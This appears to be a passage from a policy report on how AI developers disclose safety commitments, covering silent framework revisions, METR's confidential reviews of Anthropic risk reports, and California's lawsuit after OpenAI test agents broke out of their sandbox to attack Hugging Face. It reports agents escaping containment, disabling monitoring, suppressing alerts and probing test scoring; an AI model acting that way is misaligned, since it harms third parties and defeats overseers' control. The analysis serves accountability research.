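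More than a third of the later changes also come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic describes as voluntary. Outsiders can't compute a rate for the Frontier Compliance Framework, which the law does cover. Its changelog lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but when Zhu looked, the three earlier texts were no longer on the portal that hosts the framework. According to the March 2026 entry, Anthropic revised its risk tiers in all four categories to fit its "evolving threat models". Without the old text, outsiders can't tell whether the tiers became stricter or looser.

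### The Midas Project's Watchtower

Zhu's study covers three years of past documents. The Midas Project, which filed the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, tries to catch changes as they happen. Its public dashboard, Watchtower, logs edits to AI companies' safety policies, including unannounced ones, along with apparent violations.

The best-known deletion it caught was from Anthropic's transparency hub, a part of the company's website about responsible development, rather than from a safety framework. In early 2025 it noticed that Anthropic had removed several voluntary commitments made with the Biden administration in 2023, including promises to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* notes that the company appeared to have removed them without notice.

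After the press picked up the story, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company still intended to honour the commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Anthropic also promised to add a section to the page, according to All Global News' *Anthropic Removes Biden AI Policy Commitments*. None of the other cases came closer to a reversal, but this one may not have gone far. In July 2026, Anthropic linked the practices it described on the hub to other pledges, such as those from Seoul and the G7, but not to the 2023 ones. The page now offers archived copies for each half-year since January 2025, so readers can check for later deletions.

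Most of the other cases Gallagher describes from Watchtower are alleged breaches, such as those involving Grok Code Fast 1 and Google's Deep Think. The group spotted something Google hadn't disclosed about Deep Think. Google had said that the updated mode ran on an older model, but a week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher took this to suggest that the update had been running on the new model all along. Gallagher reports no case in which a company restored wording that it had deleted or loosened. Watchtower has shown that outsiders can detect unannounced edits, but there is no sign yet that this has led developers to make fewer of them.

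### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. A redline would automatically meet this requirement. The EU's code of practice already requires a changelog that explains how and why a framework changed, but an entry as vague as Microsoft's "adjusting" would probably comply.

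A legal duty to list every change to a safety framework would be a small burden. Anthropic could have described all 86 of its February 2026 changes in far fewer than the 14,000 words it wrote. The duty would also make false accounts easier to prove. At present, a developer that doesn't mention a loosened promise has usually said nothing untrue, because the new text is public and accurate. Under the duty, leaving out a material change would be a violation, and anyone could prove it by comparing the two versions, without test logs or a whistleblower.

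Developers would still decide which changes are material, but this may be less of a loophole than it seems, because Zhu's coders agreed closely on that question. Whether a change strengthens or weakens a framework is easier to dispute. More than 50 of the changes in the study did both, and a company would probably describe many of these as clarifications. A redline avoids that dispute because it needs no labels, but it shows typographical fixes as prominently as deleted promises, and after a complete rewrite it would mark almost every line. Zhu acknowledges that developers could comply in form only, by publishing redlines without flagging the important edits. The duty would also not address promises that were vague from the start, which developers seldom need to change.

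A simpler rule would require developers to keep every old version online. Anyone with both versions can find the changes in seconds using ordinary software. Zhu had to retrieve fourteen documents from the Internet Archive and couldn't get the withdrawn versions of Anthropic's compliance framework at all. Readers with little time would still be better off with a list of changes. In Europe, the AI Office already receives each update, so it could calculate the silent revision rate for every company that has signed the code.

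## Reviewers who see what the public cannot: Anthropic's risk reports

Zhu could compare only the texts that Anthropic had published, but METR, the nonprofit evaluator, has seen some of the evidence behind them. Since 2025 it has used this nonpublic material to review Anthropic's risk reports, and has published its own view of whether their conclusions are sound.

Anthropic invited METR's reviews, which no law required. METR described its access in detail but didn't say in its first two reviews whether Anthropic had paid for them. That left a possible conflict of interest unaddressed, as *Audit Cards* found most evaluation reports do. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR did declare in its later inquiry into the Hugging Face attack that it had taken no payment from OpenAI.

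| METR's review | Subject | What METR saw beyond the public text | Anthropic's power over METR's text | Effect on METR's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal review, test data, written answers, one staff interview | Check for confidential material | None |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Five redacted passages, draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Redaction and veto | One minor point reworded |
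| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 | Staff survey questions, internal review, monitoring results | Redaction and veto | None |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment, August 2026 report | Internal version of the report | Redaction and veto | Minor rewording |
| 5 November 2026 | Automated research, August 2026 report | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Redaction of anything non-public | Most of the key evidence cut from an accompanying assessment |

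### A wrong answer in the pilot

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic released the report as practice for possible future obligations, along with an internal review and one by METR.

METR asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions on which METR's conclusions would depend. One concerned the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. Anthropic cites this reasoning as evidence of what the model is doing, but the reasoning is less trustworthy if training has rewarded or punished its content. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have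 been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) recounts the exchange in an appendix.

The public couldn't have caught this, because nothing published contradicted the first answer. It came to light because METR's question led Anthropic to check, not because METR inspected training records. A company that wanted to mislead could have repeated its first answer. To guard against that, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. Anthropic let METR contact staff privately, but by publication METR had done only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model.

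An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant and nine minor, largely because Anthropic had addressed many of METR's points. METR still thought Anthropic had overstated how much its alignment tests could rule out, though it agreed that the risk was low.

Anthropic redacted technical details about training, data filtering and differences between its models. METR found the redactions reasonable but recommended summarising the material on how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between models. Anthropic then added to the public report that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power, but it did not publish the estimate itself.

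### The survey of 16 employees

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic needed to show that the model couldn't take over the work of AI research. The model had reached the ceiling of most of the company's tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own staff. It reported that none of 16 participants believed the model, given better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

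METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) objected that this overstated the result. Three of the 16 had first answered that such a replacement was likely, and two that it was already possible. They changed their answers only after Anthropic followed up with them, which might have pressured them. METR did not need special access to find this, because Anthropic had published the original answers in the model's system card.

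Two months later METR did find a mistake that it could not have found without privileged access. While reviewing another Anthropic report that relied on the same survey, it asked about the follow-ups and learned that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted this person as a no, reasoning that they were "clearly answering something different". The accurate result was that 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. Despite its access, METR had repeated the mistake in March, when it wrote that all five had changed their minds.

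METR also got to read the questionnaire, which was probably more useful than the corrected count. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was 0.1%. The survey opened with a statement that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a danger level, and the crucial question appeared under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see". Public readers saw a reassuring zero but none of these details.

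METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR based its agreement on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of science. Stein-Perlman similarly complained that published test scores don't support developers' conclusions, but METR could also rule out better evidence in the files it had received.

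METR expected Anthropic to correct the count, so it published one review of the report as it stood and another that assumed the correction. METR (2026) advised people to read the original. Without a public record of what was corrected, a more effective confidential review leaves fewer errors for the public to see, so a developer loses less by making them.

Some of what METR learned never reached the public report. In its March review, METR marked several objections "resolved by private correspondence", so outsiders have to trust that the private answers were good. Anthropic also told METR that one of its own published experiments had methodological flaws and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but more inclined to expect undiscovered errors elsewhere in the report.

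The March report contained five redactions. METR thought none of them hid much that would help the public understand the risk, but that Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little downside. After Anthropic revised the report, METR withdrew two significant and six minor objections. METR's updated review (2026) still included the complaint about the survey.

### A failure outside the scope

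METR can only find errors in the sections it reviews. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors chat with its models and rate the answers. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging, so nobody could find suspicious conversations later without going back to the raw transcripts.

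METR worked on its first three reviews during those months. None covered biological safeguards, and in May METR said it had not reviewed the sections on chemical and biological weapons. The gap was arguably more serious than anything METR corrected, and the public learned of it because Anthropic disclosed it in a risk report. That counts in favour of Anthropic's candour, but it also shows that a METR review of one chapter gives no assurance about the others.

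Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a formal role in the company's governance, could have requested an external review of the August report, but had not done so when Zvi Mowshowitz covered the report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He thought it should request one next time. METR reviewed two sections anyway. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their contribution relatively lightweight because they worked only from the internal version of the report.

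### The redactions of November 2026

METR looked much more closely at the section on automated research. It spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers. Anthropic's threshold is the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. If it reaches that point, Anthropic is supposed to take specific steps to protect its models from theft and to monitor its own AI development. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic listed a recent update to the threshold and held that its models had not reached it.

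METR disagreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. This dispute has the largest practical consequences of any between METR and Anthropic, because it concerns whether Anthropic's own commitments had taken effect. METR published the review 113 days after that date.

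The accompanying assessment estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the company's use of its own AI in research. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions freely and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

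Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would show rivals how to go faster, increasing the risk METR is worried about. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he also promised a report with the company's own analysis.

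His argument is plausible, but a company would make the same argument if the evidence were merely embarrassing, and outsiders can't tell which is the case. In 2025 Anthropic made small cuts that METR considered reasonable. By November METR could show much less of what it had found, although its access was much deeper. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, went further than the review, writing that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Anyone who doubts either judgement has little public evidence to support a challenge.

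### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees. OpenAI promised something similar. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun doing this with a team from METR.

Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may publish without prior approval. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture among the permitted redactions. METR may also say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal.

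UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying TechCrunch, describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR so far alone in the top one. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and don't need permission.

METR conducted the November assessment under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic redact anything non-public, so it did not test these terms. The new list might have made it harder for Anthropic to remove an account of how much its AI contributes to research. The first report from the embedded team should show how broadly the company interprets "architecture".

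### From invitations to required audits

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, has argued that developers should publish risk reports instead of full safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Redwood doubts that developers in a hurry will be able to make a convincing safety case for a very dangerous model. A developer that must produce one anyway has to stop or overstate its evidence, while a developer writing a risk report can admit that the risk is high. Risk reports also let a reviewer give more than a yes-or-no verdict. In May, for example, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but judged the evidence for it inadequate.

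*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, argues that public transparency alone cannot close the gap between what developers know and what outsiders can check, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. It calls for auditors to have deep, secure access to non-public information, and it defines four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers can tell a light check from a rigorous one. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At each higher level they rely less on the company's word, and level 4 is continuous verification designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. METR's early reviews belong near the bottom of this scale, since METR had to accept many of Anthropic's answers in good faith.

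Legislators have started to require such checks. California removed an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it, but Illinois will require annual audits starting in 2028. California has also pursued a public registry that would show who audits AI companies. At the federal level, companies have only made a pledge. In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord that commits them to working with independent auditors or evaluators.

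### Whether a chosen reviewer goes soft

A reviewer who depends on a company for access has a reason not to annoy it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

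Staffing is a separate weakness. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the inspectors that regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*).

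The best evidence that auditors are lenient when companies choose them comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Industrial plants there normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, re-measured some of their readings and later rewarded accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plants.

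METR has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, published a miscount and disputed whether the company had crossed its own threshold, so its record doesn't look like Gujarat's. It also has more freedom to publish than it once did. Anthropic could previously veto a whole review, but can now remove only certain categories of information. Gyges wrote before Anthropic announced the new terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered several companies, none of which had a right of approval, though METR cautioned that it hadn't designed the exercise to provide robust accountability.

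But METR agreed each time, in the pilot and in March, May and November, that the risk was low. Its agreement is consistent with the risk being low, but also with METR being willing to criticise everything except the most important conclusion. The November dispute is weaker evidence of METR's independence than it seems, because a company preparing to sell shares may not mind hearing that its AI is more powerful than it had claimed.

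Illinois's audits won't remove the conflict of interest if developers choose and pay the auditors. Random assignment would be difficult for now because few organisations could do the work. Re-checking would be easier to copy from Gujarat. Anthropic could show a second evaluator the evidence it redacted in November and let that evaluator publish its own estimate of the speed-up.

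## The Hugging Face attack and California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out a series of actions on their own, when the agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says it didn't know what the agents had done until Hugging Face told it about the attack. In November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it had misled the public about how carefully it tests its models. METR could ask Anthropic for unpublished evidence, but most people who wanted to know how OpenAI ran its tests had only its published documents.

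### From the attack to the lawsuit

OpenAI was measuring how good its models were at hacking. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The agents in the attack ran on at least two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased one. About 700 agents allegedly took part, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, and the attack lasted roughly two and a half days.

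Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own. On 16 July it published an account of more than 17,000 automated actions, before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own testing. OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The public had known about the attack for five days before OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible.

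On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published their own, Fortune reported. OpenAI had first said in July that the agents attacked Hugging Face because they reasoned it might be storing the answers to their test, but METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scoring worked.

Pennsylvania's attorney general joined 15 states in demanding answers from OpenAI, the office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, but the company was only testing it. The mistake matters because SB 53 requires a transparency report for a released model but not for one still in testing.

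The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena in September, while IBTimes UK mentions one in October. Both dates may be right, since Bonta refers to more than one subpoena. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reports that he filed the suit on 16 November and repeated his accusations in a newsletter the following Sunday. By late November the press had reported no response from OpenAI in court. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving the summons, so an answer would not have been due before mid-December.

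### What OpenAI had published about testing and monitoring

More than a year earlier, OpenAI had warned in its Preparedness Framework about autonomous models that could bypass sandboxes (isolated test environments) or monitoring. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that one focus of the job had been models getting around the infrastructure they run on.

In the February system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, which led to the Midas Project's complaint, OpenAI had also conceded that its monitoring of the model's internal use was inadequate for a formal risk report. Readers of the card could have known this five months before the attack.

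In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI made much more reassuring statements to the public, saying that it conducted its experimental sessions "under strict control and with constant oversight". The quotation is from the complaint's introduction, where Bonta paraphrases OpenAI's assurances without identifying the documents they come from. OpenAI could cite the February card in its defence, as evidence that it had disclosed the limits of its monitoring. The state could reply that a concession in a technical document about a programming tool doesn't correct a broader promise that many more people would have seen.

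During the investigation, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, more than it had made public, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

| Subject | What OpenAI had published | What emerged later | How it emerged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of GPT-5.3-Codex inside OpenAI | It reviewed use after the fact, which was not adequate for a formal risk report | OpenAI missed a two-and-a-half-day attack by agents running on other models | Hugging Face informed OpenAI |
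| Monitoring of Astra, a later model | It monitored all agentic uses, and alerts would trigger a security response | Internally deployed agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | OpenAI reported it in October (Associated Press) |
| Losses of control during testing | A smaller number of incidents | More than 80 | The state's complaint (California Attorney General) |

The monitoring failure that OpenAI reported in October may not have involved Astra, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI's statement about Astra was false. But readers of that statement couldn't have known how easily an agent might switch the monitoring off. OpenAI's documents gave readers reason to worry about its internal testing, but too little detail to know that agents were already getting out of control.

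### Reports about released models

System cards mostly describe the model that customers get. SB 53 reinforces this by tying public reports to a model's release and keeping assessments of internal use confidential. What a customer read about GPT-5.6 Sol's filters could be accurate for the product, even though OpenAI had switched those filters off for the test. Bonta alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models but "deliberately omits or removes" them while experimenting.

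The state might not have heard about the attack through SB 53 either. KQED read the act as requiring reports only on incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and as excluding tests like OpenAI's. That reading is probably too narrow, because the act also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The exclusion applies to tests designed to provoke such deception, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. If the agents also deceived OpenAI's monitors, the company may have owed the state a report, though the public wouldn't have seen it. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED he still considers it strong but doesn't think the work is finished.

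In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note that neither SB 53 nor the EU's code specifies what information about internal deployments developers should disclose or publish. They suggest questions about the models' capabilities, uses and safeguards, and about the company's rules for staff. For example, a developer would say whether its models usually run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days, what share of the changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews, and whether it had deliberately tried to make a model fool its monitors. It could update its benchmark scores after each major internal change or every 90 days, whichever came sooner.

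Honest answers from OpenAI to the questions about steering and monitors would have been informative. If a company's agents can run for days and it has never tested whether they can evade its monitoring, readers have good reason to ask what would happen if the agents tried.

But the proposal might not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model as one that does privileged work for the developer, such as AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models. The agents in July were being evaluated, not doing that kind of work. A developer could therefore answer every question about the models its staff rely on without disclosing the ones it is testing with their safeguards off. Extending the definition to any model that runs with its safeguards removed would close this gap.

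The public would also get less detail than regulators and trusted outsiders. Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing only high-level or redacted summaries of sensitive matters, because details of safeguards could help an attacker or a misaligned model get around them. They cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Someone who read only a summary of those systems could not have found them.

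### Incidents that came out late

Outsiders can't watch a developer's tests, so they depend on the developer to tell them when something goes wrong. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents in which its models misbehave. The company promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters.

Reuters found that OpenAI and other AI companies had often disclosed breakouts weeks or months afterward, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. For example, an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government health statistics portal in June, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), but the press reported it only in late September. The intrusion happened before the attack on Hugging Face, so timely disclosure would have given outsiders an early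 warning about OpenAI's agents.

An agent that reaches the internet can leave traces on other people's systems. Hugging Face detected the July attack through its own security, without needing a system card. Such detection works best when the agent does something conspicuous to an organisation that is paying attention. It doesn't work when the loss of control stays inside the developer. Bonta describes such a case, an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure in which agents allegedly obtained administrator-level access to critical systems.

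The new framework is hard to assess from its results so far. OpenAI's October report about agents disabling their monitoring suggests that the company was willing to disclose embarrassing failures. But two months after promising to err on the side of transparency, it had still reported more losses of control to the state than to the public. Some of the 80 incidents may have been trivial, or OpenAI may still have been investigating them. The company told Myrow's programme that it hadn't identified another incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

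Developers that disclose more can also look more dangerous than those that keep quiet. KQED noted in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed containment failures, and that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Chinese companies didn't mean they had avoided such failures. California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but no equivalent rule requires a developer to tell the public that its model did the hacking.

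### What the state alleges

Bonta makes two claims, and no court has ruled on either. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising robust monitoring and secure test environments while failing to comply with its internal policies. He also alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources.

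The second claim is public nuisance, which in California means harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing puts anyone with an internet-connected computer at risk. The state could win this claim by showing that OpenAI tested its models dangerously, without proving that the company's published assurances were false.

As IBTimes UK points out, OpenAI itself reported the 80 losses of control that Bonta cites, and they are not separately confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could give the impression that the others were similar. He doesn't say in the complaint's introduction how OpenAI defined a loss of control, so an agent that opened a forbidden web page might count the same as one that broke into a company.

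He also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. He says it answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is accurate, even a state official with subpoena power got little beyond public information, apart from the total number of incidents.

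The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute. SB 53 does not appear there, in the complaint's opening pages, or in IBTimes UK's summary of the two claims. Bonta could still rely on it elsewhere in the filing, which is 31 pages long according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" conduct, the state can base a claim on the violation of another statute, and SB 53 forbids a large developer to break its own safety framework. But the "internal policies" Bonta mentions may not include OpenAI's safety framework.

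Suing under the older Unfair Competition Law, rather than SB 53, has advantages for the state. SB 53 bans false statements only about catastrophic risk and a developer's framework, and it excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Under the older law, the state can challenge any business statement that was likely to deceive the public, without proving that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone. A judge can also order the company to change its practices.

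The fines could be smaller or larger than under SB 53, depending on how a judge counts violations. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the judge counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the fines would total $400,000. If the judge instead counted each person OpenAI misled, 400 people would be enough to reach the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single violation. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost it far more than the fines.

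### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the state seemed to be targeting one company for a problem all the leading developers have found. He pointed to the technical report, an independent report, stronger safeguards, notices to affected organisations and the new disclosure framework. OpenAI also denied stonewalling and said it had briefed the Attorney General's office several times.

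Pusateri has a point about other companies. Reuters found late disclosure at companies besides OpenAI, and Anthropic's models have caused incidents too. A state that sues only the developer with the best-known accident risks punishing it for a problem the whole industry shares. But OpenAI's claims about its own monitoring could still be inaccurate even if other companies have the same problem. The deception claim is about what OpenAI told people before the attack, and the statements the press quoted mostly describe what it did afterward.

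The dispute over the subpoenas is harder for outsiders to judge, because OpenAI could have given several briefings and still withheld the details Bonta wanted. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit might produce a fuller account through discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence. Myrow cautioned that this depends on the case not settling before trial. A settlement could change how OpenAI tests its models but leave the public unable to tell whether the company's earlier assurances were true.

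### Published assurances as evidence

A false assurance that goes unnoticed when a developer publishes it can still harm the company later. Suppose a developer writes that it constantly monitors its tests, which no outsider can check. If one of its AI agents then attacks another company, the state can demand records, and lawyers can compare them with the published statement. If they differ, the state can argue that the statement deceived customers, even if no law required the monitoring.

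A developer therefore has to consider both whether anyone will notice a falsehood now and whether a later event will expose it. This delayed deterrent should work best for claims that an accident would test in public, such as whether agents can reach the internet. It is much weaker for failures that stay inside the company, because outsiders may never have a reason to investigate them.

A state can also use a company's honest admissions as evidence against it. In the complaint, Bonta cites OpenAI's October report about agents disabling their monitoring and its November research report, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. He also argues that OpenAI should have foreseen this attack because it had warned about AI cyberattacks for years. OpenAI presents its recent disclosures as proof of transparency, but the state argues that some of them show its earlier assurances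 were misleading.

Campaigners have gone further with *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen and two other organisations filed against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The groups quote the companies' warnings to argue that the developers know they can't control their systems. One is Anthropic's warning, in documents it filed with the SEC to prepare for selling shares, that insurers might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Securities law requires companies to disclose serious risks to investors, so Anthropic couldn't simply have left this one out.

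A cautious lawyer might conclude that a developer should write less, and less precisely, about its internal tests. "We monitor every test" could become "We use a range of monitoring techniques", which stays true even if none of them works. Anthropic had already kept its legally binding framework much less detailed than its voluntary one. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer which discloses high autonomy or limited human oversight could attract regulatory scrutiny, and that redaction can't remove this risk entirely. The record that disclosures create is also useful to anyone preparing a lawsuit, although Charnock and colleagues argue that it builds trust by letting outsiders check later claims against it.

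But disclosing less also carries risks. Google, Meta and SpaceX are defendants in the campaigners' suit, although in July KQED had found no public disclosure of containment failures by them. Bonta also treats OpenAI's lack of transparency as a reason to sue. And OpenAI still published its research on supervising capable models after receiving the first subpoena. It did so before the lawsuit, though, so this is little evidence of how the company's lawyers will edit the next system card.

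Legislators could bar the use of prompt incident reports as proof of liability, while leaving safety assurances open to challenge. But one document can be both an incident report and proof that an assurance was false, as with OpenAI's October report. Protecting that report would encourage other developers to publish similar ones, though it would also deprive California of some of its best evidence on whether OpenAI's monitoring worked as promised.

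## Company accounts: who reads the filings and who uncovers fraud

The disputes over AI developers' documents are too few and too recent to show whether outside readers keep disclosures truthful. Company accounts provide several decades of data on thousands of firms. Listed US companies file annual reports and shorter quarterly ones in EDGAR, the SEC's online database. Its servers log every visit, so researchers can compare the number of readers with later evidence that a company's accounts were false.

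### Who opens an annual report

A server log typically records the time of each request, the page requested and the visitor's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. The SEC began releasing this data after two finance professors filed a freedom-of-information request in 2013, according to the University of Notre Dame's *EDGAR Server Log*.

*The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (Loughran and McDonald, 2017) found that investors requested the average listed company's annual report only 28.4 times immediately after it came out, fewer than the researchers had expected. The study used logs from 2003 to 2012 from EDGAR, the SEC's online filing database. Companies without publicly traded shares got almost as many requests per day, though hardly anyone could have been reading their reports in order to trade the shares. The SEC treats a prospectus filed in EDGAR as delivered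 to the buyer, but evidently few people open even annual reports there.

The count understates how many people see the figures in a filing. Li and Sun, in *Information Acquisition and Expected Returns*, note that the logs miss people who get them from a company's own website, Yahoo Finance or Bloomberg. Researchers also usually discard automated mass downloads, so a data company that copies every filing and resells the figures to thousands of clients may not be counted. The 28.4 is best read as the number of visits by people who wanted the original document, with its footnotes and warnings, soon after it appeared.

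In *The Determinants and Consequences of Information Acquisition via EDGAR*, Drake, Roulstone and Thornock (2015) examined all traffic on the servers of EDGAR, the US database of company filings, from 2008 to 2011. The average user visited very few times per quarter, while a small group used the database almost daily and opened many filings. The exact number of people in that group is unknown because a whole office can share one IP address in the server logs. Traffic was higher for companies that had announced a restatement (a correction of earlier accounts) or whose shares had done badly. Some of the reading therefore happens after trouble surfaces, much as California's lawyers went back to OpenAI's assurances after the Hugging Face attack.

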